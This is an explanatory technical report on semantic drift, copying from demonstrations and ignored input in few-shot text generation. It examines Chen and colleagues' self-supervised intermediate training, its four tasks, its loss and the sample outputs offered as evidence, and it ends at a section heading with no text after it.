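# Semantic drift, copying and ignored input in few-shot text generation, and the effect of intermediate training

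## Few-shot prompting and three ways an output can fail its input

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A pretrained language model has been trained only to do this, on a very large body of web pages, books and other writing, and not to follow instructions. Few-shot prompting gets such a model to do a particular task without further training. The user writes a few solved examples, adds an unsolved case and lets the model continue the text. Researchers also call this in-context learning. Any information about the task comes from the prompt, and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

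The method became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it as giving the model K pairs of context and completion, followed by one final context for the model to complete. They usually set K between 10 and 100, about as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. Their simplest illustration, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, is a list of English words with their French translations, ending with "cheese" and an arrow but no translation.

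Sometimes the continuation has little to do with the new case. The model writes about something else or answers with a name from the solved examples. Chen, Du and colleagues (2022) reported in *Improving In-Context Few-Shot Learning via Self-Supervised Training* that an extra stage of training made a model better at using the new case and at doing what the task requires. Judging that claim requires identifying exactly what went wrong in a given output, because several different faults look alike.

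### A worked prompt

Here is a complete, invented prompt, with the "Input" and "Output" labels that Chen and colleagues used.

```
Answer the question with a single span of the passage.

Input: Passage: The ferry to Brannock leaves at dawn. Tobias Reed
has been its captain since 1988. Question: Who is the captain?
Output: Tobias Reed

Input: Passage: The Harlow mill burned down in 1911. Agnes Pell
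paid for a new one. Question: Who paid for the new mill?
Output: Agnes Pell

Input: Passage: The town library opened in 1926. Its first
librarian, Ruth Amsel, bought most of the books from a retired
teacher, Daniel Voss. Question: Who sold books to the library?
Output:
```

The ferry and mill examples are the demonstrations, each made of an input and its output. The library passage and its question are the task input. The opening line states the task requirement that the answer must be a stretch of words from the passage.

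To continue this text, the model computes a probability for each token that might follow the last "Output:". A decoding program picks one, say "Daniel", and adds it to the text. The model then computes the probabilities for the token after that, and so on until a line break ends the answer. Write d₁ to d_K for the demonstrations, x for the task input and y for an output of T tokens. The probability of the whole output is then a product over its tokens:

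$$p(y \mid d_1,\dots,d_K,x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t \mid d_1,\dots,d_K,x,y_{<t})$$

The left-hand side is the usual way of writing the problem, as in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025). Giving x its own letter is slightly misleading, because the model receives one long string in which a line break like the others separates the mill from the library.

Pretraining does not supply the missing boundary either. The training loss adds up −log p for each token given the tokens before it, and Brown and colleagues list as one limitation of their approach that this objective "weights every token equally". In a training document shaped like the prompt above, predicting "dawn" in the ferry passage would count as much as predicting the final answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the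 general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

A good enough predictor would still give "Daniel Voss" the highest probability, because in both solved blocks the output is a phrase from the passage directly above it. But the model has to infer that pattern, and the same two blocks also fit cruder ones. A person's name follows "Output:" in both, names that occur once in a document tend to occur again, and "Agnes Pell" was the most recent text to follow "Output:". A model that relies on these patterns will produce a plausible but wrong answer.

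GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, show how much accuracy can depend on this inference. Brown and colleagues point out that a standard language model has no indication that the answer must be exactly one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, though the prompt without demonstrations also had a different layout. The same few-shot layout cut the accuracy of the smallest model in the family by almost 20%. Demonstrations help when a model can infer what they have in common, but can lower its accuracy otherwise.

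### Drift, copying and ignored input

Suppose the model answers the library question with "a travelling bookseller". The phrase is fluent and names the kind of person who sells books to libraries, but the passage mentions no bookseller. This is semantic drift, where the output's meaning moves away from the task input even though its form may be right.

"Agnes Pell" is a copying error, a wrong output that reproduces content from a demonstration. Demonstrations are there for the model to imitate, so the user wants a short answer in the form of a bare name, and the error is in copying this particular name. If Agnes Pell really had sold the library its books, the match would not be an error. Such coincidences are rare with names but very common when there are only a few fixed labels. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), which studies models that label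 images, uses a "copy rate", the share of predictions equal to the label of the latest demonstration. That share can include correct predictions, so the copy rate needs a second test, in which the experimenters shuffle the demonstrations' labels. If shuffling changes nothing, the model is ignoring what the demonstrations contain, which is different from ignoring the task input.

Ignored input means that the output would be much the same if the task input were different. In the notation above,

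$$p(y \mid d_1,\dots,d_K,x)\approx p(y \mid d_1,\dots,d_K,x')$$

for some quite different task input x′. This is a claim about at least two runs of the model, so no single output can establish it. One would have to swap the library for, say, a passage about a bridge, ask who designed it, and see whether "Agnes Pell" comes back.

If the model also names the mill's benefactor when asked about the bridge and whatever else one tries, then its answer to the library question made all three errors at once. It copied a demonstration, it did not depend on the task input, and it had nothing to do with where the library got its books. The errors can also occur separately. If the question were "When did the library open?" and the model answered "1911", the year of the mill fire, it would have copied again, but the kind of answer would fit the question, so the model could not have ignored its input altogether.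 A model that answers "John Smith" to everything ignores its input without copying. The answer "A travelling bookseller" probably depended on the passage, since an input about a bridge would be unlikely to prompt it. A model can even ignore its input and answer correctly, since one that always writes "True" is right on every item for which that is the answer.

The output "Ruth Amsel" meets the stated requirement, since it is a single span from the right passage and names a person. But it is wrong, because she bought the books and did not sell them. The model misread the task input, which is a fourth kind of error, separate from the other three. (The output does copy words, but from the passage, where the task requires the model to find them.) Chen and colleagues report a real case in which a pretrained model took a phrase from the correct passage that answered a different question. Counting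 every wrong answer as a failure to use the input would wrongly include cases like this one, in which the model clearly used it.

### Several meanings of "semantic drift"

The term "semantic drift" is older than few-shot prompting, and researchers have used it for different things. In *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering*, Zhang and Bansal (2019) studied systems that write a question to fit a given passage and answer. In their example, the passage says that philosophers such as John Locke advocated the principle of separating powers, while others, such as Thomas Hobbes, opposed it. The given answer is Locke, but the baseline system asked who opposed "the principle of enlightenment", which the passage never mentions. The closest sensible reading of that question has Hobbes as its answer.

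Their diagnosis is still relevant to prompted models. They conjectured that the problem came from training by "teacher forcing" alone, in which a model learns to predict each next word from the correct words before it. They suggested that such a system behaves like "a question language model with some loose context constraint". Theirs was a small network built for one task and given no demonstrations, so drift evidently does not require a few-shot prompt. They also use the word broadly. A question can stay within the passage and still count as drifted because the given answer does not fit it, which is close to the Ruth Amsel error.

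Chen and colleagues treat semantic drift as a matter of degree. They gave their pretrained model the fact that pollen seeds come from male gametes of plants and instructed it to rearrange the fact into a question. It wrote "What might cause harm to plants?" After extra training, the same model produced a question that was also wrong but kept the phrase "male gametes of plants". They call the pretrained model's drift more severe because this phrase is more specific and more relevant to the task input than "plants" alone.

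*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) treats drift as something that happens over the length of a text. Spataru and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 models write short biographies and found that the text tended to begin with correct facts and go on to false ones. In 37% of the biographies by the largest model, this shift came within the first tenth of the facts. They note that the term has had various meanings and propose a definition to cover them, in which text diverges from the subject set by the prompt and increasingly loses relevance, coherence or truthfulness. The definition is reasonable as a general one but fits few-shot answers poorly. They measure the order in which true and false facts appear, and a two-word answer is too short for that. Their prompt also contained only a person's name, so they judged the text by whether it was true of the world. The output in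 the library example has to be judged against the passage, so even a true remark about libraries would count as drift if it departed from the passage.

The umbrella term "semantic drift" has no settled meaning. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) applies it to changes in what a program does after a model has modernized its code. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a reading passage whose wording moves away from an earlier version as people edit it. This report uses the term much as Chen and colleagues do, for output whose meaning moves away from the task input. Misreadings of the right passage do not count as drift, and an output does not count merely because it is false.

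### How the outputs are produced and scored

For tasks in which their models had to write an answer, Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Running the same prompt again gives the same output, so a copied name is not the result of random sampling. It can still be only slightly more probable than an alternative. If "Agnes" has a probability of 0.35 and "Daniel" 0.33, the output is "Agnes Pell", which doesn't show how close the two were. Greedy decoding can also miss an answer that is more probable as a whole but starts with a less probable token. For free-form answers, Brown and colleagues guarded against this with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step (four, in their case).

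Chen and colleagues scored the resulting text with ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures that came out of research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest common subsequence of an output and a reference answer, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the output gives a precision, dividing by the length of the reference gives a recall, and the usual score combines the two. For an output of m words and a reference of n words it comes to

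$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot \mathrm{LCS}}{m+n}$$

With "Daniel Voss" as the reference, "Agnes Pell", "Ruth Amsel" and "a travelling bookseller" all score zero, so ROUGE-L does not distinguish between copying errors, misreadings and drift. It can also score a wrong output above a correct one. "The library bought most of its books from a retired teacher called Daniel Voss" is correct but scores only 0.25 because it is fourteen words long. The drifted question about harm to plants scores 0.29, although it shares only "what" and "plants" with its reference, "what seeds come from male gametes of plants?"

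*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human verdicts on 200 answers to factual questions, counting an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score reached 0.3. Agreement with the human verdicts was 0.14, against 0.72 for a language model acting as judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap on an ordinary sample is probably smaller. When they added demonstrations to the prompt, ROUGE-L agreed more closely with the judge's verdicts, apparently because the answers took on the form of the references. A model can therefore score higher on ROUGE-L by learning the form of the answers, without reading the passage any better.

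That possibility is a concern for the remedy Chen and colleagues proposed, intermediate training. This is an extra round of training after pretraining and before the model is used on the tasks of interest. Unlike few-shot prompting, it changes the weights. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, call such a stage "warmup" and say it is used because most pretraining text does not look like a few-shot prompt. Earlier researchers had mostly used human-labelled datasets. Chen and colleagues instead built their training tasks automatically from plain text and laid them out as runs of inputs and outputs, like the prompt above. They computed the loss only on the outputs, so words such as "dawn" in an input no longer counted towards it.

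## How self-supervised intermediate training works

Researchers had tried to improve few-shot answers by choosing or reordering the demonstrations, or by rescoring the outputs. Chen and colleagues hypothesised that a model would handle few-shot prompts better if it first trained on tasks in the same format, which is rare in pretraining text. Their tasks are self-supervised, meaning that a program takes ordinary text and turns one part of it into an input and another part into the output.

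The extra training stage was an older idea that began with labelled tasks. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, took pretrained models such as Google's BERT, trained them on a large labelled dataset, such as one for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then trained them again on the target task. With the best intermediate task for each target, BERT's test score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, rose from 80.4 to 81.8. In one of their four intermediate tasks, which needed no human labels, a program swapped a few pairs of words in sentences from books, and the model had to tell altered sentences from real ones. On the development data, this task raised the average score of GPT, an early OpenAI model, from 75.4 to 76.6 but lowered BERT's from 80.8 to 77.4. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer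 Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, tried 110 pairings of intermediate and target tasks and also found both gains and losses. They conjectured that some models had forgotten part of what they learned in pretraining. All these experiments still ended with training on the target task. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, dropped that step. They trained a model on labelled tasks, with several solved examples in each training sequence, and then gave it new tasks through the prompt alone.

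Model developers now call a stage between pretraining and later training "mid-training". The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the typical data as specialised material, such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, mixed with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and longer contexts among the aims of mid-training. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' stage was small and had one narrow purpose.

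### Four tasks from one text

Every training example starts as three or more consecutive sentences from a document. Here is an invented text of the minimum length:

> A shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854. Its last keeper, Hugh Marr, lit the lamp every evening. In 1971 the coastguard replaced him with an electric timer.

For next sentence generation, the program makes the last sentence the output and everything before it the input.

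```
Input: A shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854. Its last
keeper, Hugh Marr, lit the lamp every evening.
Output: In 1971 the coastguard replaced him with an electric timer.
```

Masked word prediction hides between one and twenty words of the text behind a symbol, and the hidden words become the output.

```
Input: A shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854. Its last
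keeper, Hugh Marr, @@@ every evening. In 1971 the coastguard replaced
him with an electric timer.
Output: lit the lamp
```

The program picks the symbol at random from nine strings, because varying the symbol worked better than fixing it in preliminary experiments. In Chen and colleagues' example, one symbol stands for a run of four words, just as one stands for three here. They do not specify how to write the output when the hidden words are in separate places, so anyone rebuilding the task has to choose a convention.

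Last phrase prediction removes the last phrase of the final sentence. The phrase begins at the sentence's last function word, which the program finds using a list of words such as "the", "of", "with" and "had". In the lighthouse text that word is "an", so the phrase is "an electric timer". The program puts "Question:" before the shortened sentence and a question mark after it.

```
Input: A shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854. Its last
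keeper, Hugh Marr, lit the lamp every evening. Question: In 1971 the
coastguard replaced him with?
Output: an electric timer.
```

*Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022), the first author's doctoral thesis, adds that the function word must be in the second half of the sentence. The sentence in the published illustration ends in "the contents of documents". Under the rule, the program should cut at "of", but the printed answer begins at "the".

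The same task also has a classification version, in which the input proposes an answer and the model has to judge it.

```
Input: A shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854. Its last
keeper, Hugh Marr, lit the lamp every evening. Question: In 1971 the
coastguard replaced him with? Answer: an unpaid apprentice.
Output: False
```

Wrong answers are phrases that begin with the same function word as the correct answer but come from other sentences, so the model cannot reject them on grammar alone. The labels can be "True" and "False", "Yes" and "No", or their initials, but the positive label always marks a correct answer.

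The fourth task, which Chen and colleagues simply call classification, uses whole passages of four types. A passage can be original text, the same sentences in shuffled order, text from a different document, or a mixture in which half the sentences come from another document. Each training sequence combines original text with one or two of the other types, and the program decides afresh for each sequence which label word stands for which type. In a sequence that contrasts original with shuffled text, this could be one of the examples:

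```
Input: In 1971 the coastguard replaced him with an electric timer. A
shipping company built the Corrie lighthouse in 1854. Its last keeper,
Hugh Marr, lit the lamp every evening.
Output: True
```

Here "True" means "shuffled", but in the next sequence it may mean "original". When there are three types, the labels come from sets such as "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". Because a label's meaning can vary between sequences, the model has to infer it from the earlier examples.

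### Joining the examples and computing the loss

The program then picks examples of one task at random and writes them one after another, with line breaks between them, until the sequence reaches 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues call the result an instance. A shortened one for last phrase prediction looks like this:

```
Input: A shipping company built ... Question: In 1971 the coastguard
replaced him with?
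Output: an electric timer.
Input: The orchard at Stell has ... Question: Its owners now sell the
cider to?
Output: a pub.
Input: The road over the hills ... Question: Last year snow closed it for
most of?
Output: the winter.
```

This has the form of a few-shot prompt without the instruction at the top. Real examples are much longer than these. The thesis reports averages of 3.5 to 7.2 examples per instance, depending on the text source, or roughly 280 to 590 tokens per example if the instances are full.

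Let an instance contain n examples, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and outputs y₁ to yₙ. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p(y_{i,t}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y_{i-1},x_i,y_{i,<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one output, and the outer sum over the outputs. Input tokens appear only to the right of the conditioning bar, so the loss has no terms for predicting them.

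Each term has the same form as the probability of an answer in few-shot prompting, with the earlier pairs serving as the demonstrations. This is because the model can use every token before the one it is predicting and none after it, so when it predicts "a pub." its input already includes the lighthouse example and its answer. The first output in an instance trains the model with no demonstrations, the second with one, and the third with two, all in a single pass through the text. Because the first example in each instance has no demonstration, a source that averages 3.5 examples per instance has 29% of its examples without one.

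Researchers differ on which tokens to include in the loss. Min and colleagues also joined several examples of one task but included only the last output, so each sequence taught the model only one answer. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, include every output, as Chen and colleagues did, and point out that the number of examples in a sequence then acts much like a batch size. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, went back to including every token. Their sequences consist of whole paragraphs with no separate inputs and outputs, and they argue that including more tokens in the loss helps a model keep the abilities it already has.

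Chen and colleagues do not discuss a side effect of counting only output tokens in the loss. If all output tokens count equally, a 25-token next sentence counts about 25 times as much as a one-token label. The four tasks supplied equal numbers of instances, but the two with labels as outputs probably had much less influence on the model's weights than their share of the instances would suggest.

Choosing the examples at random also matters, because the earlier examples can then show what kind of answer to give but rarely contain the answer. An example about an orchard, for instance, has no information about a lighthouse. *Contrast Matters* (2026), which studied this kind of training on translation and on turning questions into database queries, found that models trained with random examples gained little from a related example in the prompt.

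### Models, data and hardware

Chen and colleagues started from two pretrained models from *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021). The smaller model has 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and the larger has 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. Both are much smaller than GPT-3. Both were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

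The text for the new tasks came from the corpus that *RoBERTa* (2019) describes. Chen and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents from each of three parts: books together with Wikipedia, news articles, and web pages. They also took 10,000 from a collection of story-like web texts, whose documents are much longer. All of these collections were already in the two models' pretraining data, so any improvement from the extra stage is unlikely to come from new facts.

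Chen and colleagues report about one million training instances, 250,000 for each task. They trained the smaller model for ten passes over the data, which took about a day on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and the larger model for five passes, which took about three days on two V100s. They tried nine learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and two rates of attention dropout (randomly switching off connections during training), and kept the settings that did best on development data.

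These figures are inconsistent if every instance is 2,048 tokens long. Ten passes over a million such instances come to about 20 billion tokens. Based on the training compute that Artetxe and colleagues list, the smaller model would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to process them, but a V100 can perform only 1.1 × 10¹⁹ in a day at its theoretical peak of 125 trillion per second. The larger model's schedule exceeds the peak by a similar factor. Most likely, the million counts single examples, not full sequences. Both runs would then have used between 30% and 45% of the hardware's peak, a plausible rate, and the smaller model would have seen closer to 4 billion tokens than 20 billion. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle this first, because the two readings differ more than fivefold in the amount of training.

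### Solving the tasks without reading the input

Training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrives at it. If a model could do well on the self-supervised tasks by ignoring the current input or copying an earlier output, intermediate training would strengthen the errors it is meant to reduce.

Neither strategy helps the model much in next sentence generation. A stock sentence would match few of the words in the real one, and copying the end of the orchard text would not help continue the lighthouse text. But many different sentences could follow the same text. "The lamp burned whale oil until 1890" would follow the first two sentences about as well as the true continuation, so the model learns to stay on the subject more than to meet an exact requirement. It could also do the task without any demonstrations, since it continued texts throughout pretraining.

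In masked word prediction, the program hides words at random and the model predicts them from the surrounding words. The nearest words are often enough, and a model can usually restore a missing "the" or "of" without following the passage. Earlier outputs again don't help. Copying from the current passage sometimes works, for example when the hidden word is a name that occurs twice, and that habit would also help with questions like the one about the library.

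LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, inspired Chen and colleagues' last phrase prediction task. However, their automatic rule doesn't check whether the earlier sentences are needed to predict the phrase. For example, one can complete "Last year snow closed it for most of" with "the winter" without reading them. The generation version therefore trains the model to use its input, but not necessarily the whole passage.

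In the classification version, if correct and wrong answers are equally common, the model can be right half the time while ignoring both the passage and the proposed answer, either by always writing "False" or by repeating the previous label. To do better, it has to compare the proposed answer with the passage. This may not take close reading, because the wrong answers come from other sentences and many will be about something unrelated. A wrong answer like "an overdue tax return" would be more typical than "an unpaid apprentice", which is a harder case than most.

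In an appendix, Chen and colleagues note that the fourth task, which uses original and altered passages, requires comparisons across examples, while a model can solve the other three from the input within each example. If an instance mixes original text from one document with text from another, every passage is coherent and in order, so the model can't tell a passage's type from that passage alone. It has to identify which earlier passages share the same subject and give the new passage their label. With shuffled text, the model can detect the disorder from the current input, but it still needs an earlier example to determine whether "True" means "shuffled". In both cases, it can only guess the first label in an instance.

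Copying an earlier output is therefore the correct method in this task, provided that the model copies from the matching example and not simply the latest one. Many experiments on in-context learning have a similar design. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) points out that in earlier set-ups a model could succeed by copying a label from the context or by memorising pairs of items and labels. It introduces a set-up in which the item may be absent from the context, so that the model must infer the task. The classification task lies somewhere between the two, because its passages differ and the model can succeed by searching for a similar input but not an identical one.

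A model can learn to judge similarity crudely, by topic alone. Contrasting one document with another resembles next sentence prediction, an older pretraining task in which BERT judged whether two segments of text belonged together. Chen's thesis reports that a model trained on that task reached 90.5% on it but only 52.0%, about the level of guessing, when asked whether two segments were in the right order. The model had learned to recognise a change of topic but nothing about coherence. Instances with text from a different document probably allow the same shortcut, but those with shuffled sentences do not, because shuffling doesn't change the topic.

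The changing labels are essential. If "True" always meant "original", the model could learn that meaning once and then ignore the earlier examples, at least for shuffled and mixed text. Bornschein and colleagues describe how Wei and colleagues took the principle further in 2023 by replacing meaningful labels with random identifiers, so that a model could not rely on the words' usual meanings. Gu and colleagues rebuilt the four tasks to compare them with their own method, and they mention only "True" and "False" as classification labels. If their version also kept the meanings fixed, it lacked the feature that forces a model to use its demonstrations.

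Three of the four tasks mostly train a model to take content from the current input and only the form of the answer from earlier examples, which could plausibly reduce copying errors. There is less reason to expect the model to follow task requirements better, because no training example contains an instruction. A model could learn from the examples that answers should be short phrases, but it never practises following an instruction such as "Answer the question with a single span of the passage".

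## What samples of generated text show

Chen and colleagues show the larger model's output for four prompts before and after the extra training. They offer these samples as evidence that the trained model is better at using the task input and at doing what the task requires.

All four prompts come from the dataset *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS*. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built it by taking instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers, who are paid to write and answer test questions online, and splitting them into 61 small tasks. Each task has a one-sentence prompt, a fuller definition, positive examples to follow and usually some negative examples to avoid. Chen and colleagues used the positive examples as demonstrations.

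### The questions the model had to write

The pollen example above comes from a task that asks the model to turn a science fact into a question by rearranging the words. The fact is "Pollen seeds come from male gametes of plants", and the reference question is "what seeds come from male gametes of plants?" The pretrained model wrote "What might cause harm to plants?" After the extra training, it wrote "What would you use to measure the number of male gametes of plants?"

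The trained model's question keeps a more specific phrase from the fact than the pretrained model's does, so Chen and colleagues consider its drift less severe. But the rest of the question is as far from the fact as the pretrained model's. The fact is about where pollen comes from, while the trained model's question is about a measuring instrument, which nobody could name from the fact. The question is also not a simple rearrangement of the fact, because only the last four of its thirteen words come from it. Both models kept the end of the fact and made up the rest, but the trained model kept more.

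Neither "harm" nor "measure" is in the fact, so the words may have come from the demonstrations. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the 2021 study, quotes another fact from this task, "graduations are used for measuring the volume of substances". If one of the demonstrations was also about measuring, the trained model may have copied its question and changed one phrase to "male gametes of plants". A demonstration about something harmful would similarly explain the pretrained model's question. Chen and colleagues don't print the demonstrations or discuss this possibility. The Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the dataset offers the tasks for download, so a text search could show whether the questions were copied. Without that search, "drift" is a provisional label for both questions.

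In the other writing task, the model must write a question about how long an event lasts. In the input sentence, a man named Spear sees "the great man" and blushes, and his look of despair slowly gives way to hope and gratitude. The reference question is "How long did Spear see the great man?" The pretrained model wrote "How long did he stay in the Embassy?" and the trained model wrote "How long did it take for Spear to look at the great man?" Chen and colleagues again find the pretrained model's drift more severe, but they don't argue for this case separately.

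Mishra and colleagues print one of this task's positive examples, in which the input says that Jack played basketball after school and was then very tired, and the output is "How long did Jack play basketball?" Both models' questions also begin with "How long did", which is the kind of imitation the user wants. The Embassy is in neither Spear's sentence nor Jack's. It could be in another demonstration, since tasks in the dataset have 4.9 positive examples on average, or the model may have supplied it as a plausible place to meet a great man.

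Going beyond the sentence isn't always an error in this task. For a sentence in which Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again, the reference question is "How long had they known each other?", which shares no content words with the sentence. Another reference looks like a mistake. Mishra and colleagues print a sentence in which a "hail crackled across the comm" and Tara returned to the helm. The hail is almost certainly a call over a ship's radio, but the question writer seems to have taken it for weather and asked "How long was the storm?", so people drift on this task too. The Embassy question is worse than the one about Preetam and Nandini because nothing in Spear's sentence implies an embassy.

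The trained model's question is at least about the right people, but it is odd to ask how long Spear took to look at the man when the sentence begins with Spear already seeing him. The natural question is about the despair that "slowly disappeared", though neither the model's question nor the reference question is about that.

### The questions it had to answer

In the other two prompts, the model must answer a question with a single span from a passage. One passage is about a man who won a scholarship to the Royal Academy of Music, and later mentions Sir Alexander Mackenzie as principal of "the Academy". The question is about the full name of the school Mackenzie led. The pretrained model answered "Oliver", and the trained model answered "the Royal Academy of Music".

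Chen and colleagues report that the name "Oliver" comes from the demonstrations, not the passage. They group this output with the two drifted questions, but it is better described as a copying error. It is the only one of the eight outputs whose content they trace to a demonstration. The name also doesn't fit the question, which asks for a school.

It is unclear whether Oliver was the answer to an earlier question or only appeared in an earlier passage. If he was the answer, the model may have only repeated it. If he was only in the passage, the model may have followed the instruction to pick a span but picked it from the wrong passage. The phrase "full name" may also have misled the model, if the demonstrations asked for people's full names.

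The trained model's answer is correct and is the only clear success among the eight outputs. The passage gives the school's full name in one place but calls it only "the Academy" where it mentions Mackenzie, so the model had to connect the two names.

The last passage, about pop punk, says that Epitaph Records, founded by Brett Gurewitz of the band Bad Religion, "was the base for many future pop punk bands". It later says that many punk rock devotees criticise bands such as Blink-182, then quotes a critic, Christine Di Bella. The question asks for the full name of the person who is very critical of modern mainstream pop punk bands. The reference answer is Christine Di Bella. The pretrained model answered 'the "Bad Religion"' and the trained model answered "many punk rock devotees".

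Chen and colleagues say the pretrained model's answer, "Bad Religion", is wrong because it names the base for future pop punk bands and not the critic. In the passage, however, the base is Epitaph Records, and Bad Religion is the founder's band. Their mistake is easy to make because "Bad Religion" comes directly before "was the base". A simpler explanation is that the question asked for a person and the model named a band. The band appears in the right passage, so the model misread the passage rather than drifting from it or copying from a demonstration.

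They call the trained model's answer "partially correct", since the devotees do criticise mainstream pop punk. But the question asks for one person's full name, which is in the passage, so the answer is wrong. The model seems to have used the part of the question about criticism and ignored the request for a name.

The extra training may even have encouraged this error. In last phrase prediction, the model restores the final phrase of a sentence, which would have been "by many punk rock devotees" if the sentence about the devotees had ended there. A model with a lot of practice at this could treat a question about who criticises pop punk as a sentence to complete. Running the same prompt on a model trained without last phrase prediction would test this guess.

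### Tracing each part of an output to its source

Readings like these are easier to check if the reader takes the same steps with every output:

1. List the names, other content words and claims in the output. Leave out anything the task itself calls for, such as "How long did".
2. Look for each item in the task input and then in the demonstrations. An item that is only in a demonstration suggests copying. An item in neither suggests drift, unless the task input implies it. An item in both could have come from either.
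3. Ask separately whether the output meets the task requirement and whether it is correct.

Applied to the eight outputs, with the demonstrations known only in part, the steps give this:

| Model | Output | In the task input | Not in the task input | Task requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | What might cause harm to plants? | plants | cause, harm | Not a rearrangement |
| Trained | What would you use to measure …? | male gametes of plants | use, measure, number | Not a rearrangement |
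| Pretrained | How long did he stay in the Embassy? | "he", if it means Spear | stay, Embassy | About duration, but not based on the sentence |
| Trained | How long did it take for Spear …? | Spear, look, the great man | take | Met, though the wording is odd |
| Pretrained | Oliver | nothing | Oliver (in a demonstration) | Not a span of the passage |
| Trained | the Royal Academy of Music | everything | nothing | Met, and the answer is correct |
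| Pretrained | the "Bad Religion" | Bad Religion | the quotation marks | Almost a span, but not a person |
| Trained | many punk rock devotees | everything | nothing | A span, but not a person's name |

In three of the four pairs, the trained model's output takes more of its content from the task input. In the fourth, on pop-punk, both answers come from the passage. The samples therefore largely support Chen and colleagues' reading that the trained model makes more use of its input. The evidence that it also follows task requirements better is weaker. The improvement is clear for the Royal Academy and arguable for Spear, but the trained model did not rearrange the pollen fact or name the critic. This is about what one would expect, since the training data contained no instructions.

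Looking up single words misses some errors, so the list in the first step includes claims. Mishra and colleagues give examples from BART, a 140-million-parameter model that they trained on other tasks from the dataset. BART was supposed to turn the fact "If someone is not breathing, begin with ventilation" into a question, but it wrote "If someone is breathing, begin with ventilation." Every word is in the task input, but the advice is reversed. BART also turned the fact about graduations into "How many substances are there in volume?", which takes its nouns from the fact but makes no sense.

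Running the model without any demonstrations is another way to check for suspected copying. If "Oliver" still appeared, the demonstrations could not be the whole explanation. The Allen Institute for AI's *Natural Instructions* repository contains GPT-3's outputs on these tasks, and each file name records how many examples the prompt contained. One file it lists is for outputs generated with no examples in the prompt, on a passage-question task that Chen and colleagues also used. The same comparison would be straightforward for their models.

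### How far four pairs can take the argument

The pairs show that a pretrained model of this size can answer a question about a school by giving a name from a demonstration, and that after the extra training it can answer the same question correctly.

The four published examples don't show how often the training improves an output. Chen and colleagues evaluated each model on 100 examples per task, and the four prompts appear to come from three tasks, so each model wrote about 300 outputs for those tasks. The paper doesn't explain how the four were chosen. If the training had no effect on average, it might have improved 30 of the 300 outputs, made 30 worse and left the other 240 about as good. Picking four of the 30 improvements would then produce a table just like the published one. The paper includes no pair in which the pretrained model did better, though even one would have been informative.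 Chen's thesis reprints the same four examples.

Even four pairs chosen at random would be too few to compare the models. If neither model were better and every comparison were a coin toss, the trained model would still win all four one time in sixteen. With 30 random pairs, it would win 21 or more only about 2% of the time, so such a result would be hard to put down to luck.

The choice of tasks also affects the impression the samples give. The table covers question writing and question answering, where the larger model's average scores rose most after intermediate training. Its scores fell on tasks that ask for a small change to a text. The smaller model's score for question writing dropped by half after the same training, so its samples might have given a very different impression.

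Chen and colleagues knew which model had written each output, and in the pop-punk case they described the trained model's wrong answer as partially correct and misdescribed the pretrained model's answer. Nothing suggests bad faith, and both answers are wrong in different ways. But a rater who sees the two outputs in random order, without the models' names, can't favour either model, even by accident. Having two raters would also show how often careful readers disagree, which could be fairly often on a question as odd as the one the trained model wrote about Spear.

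The pairs also can't show which part of the training made the difference. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, to test the effect of extra training alone, but the table includes none of that copy's outputs. If that copy also answered "the Royal Academy of Music", the correction would not be evidence that the self-supervised tasks in particular had helped.

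### Larger counts by hand

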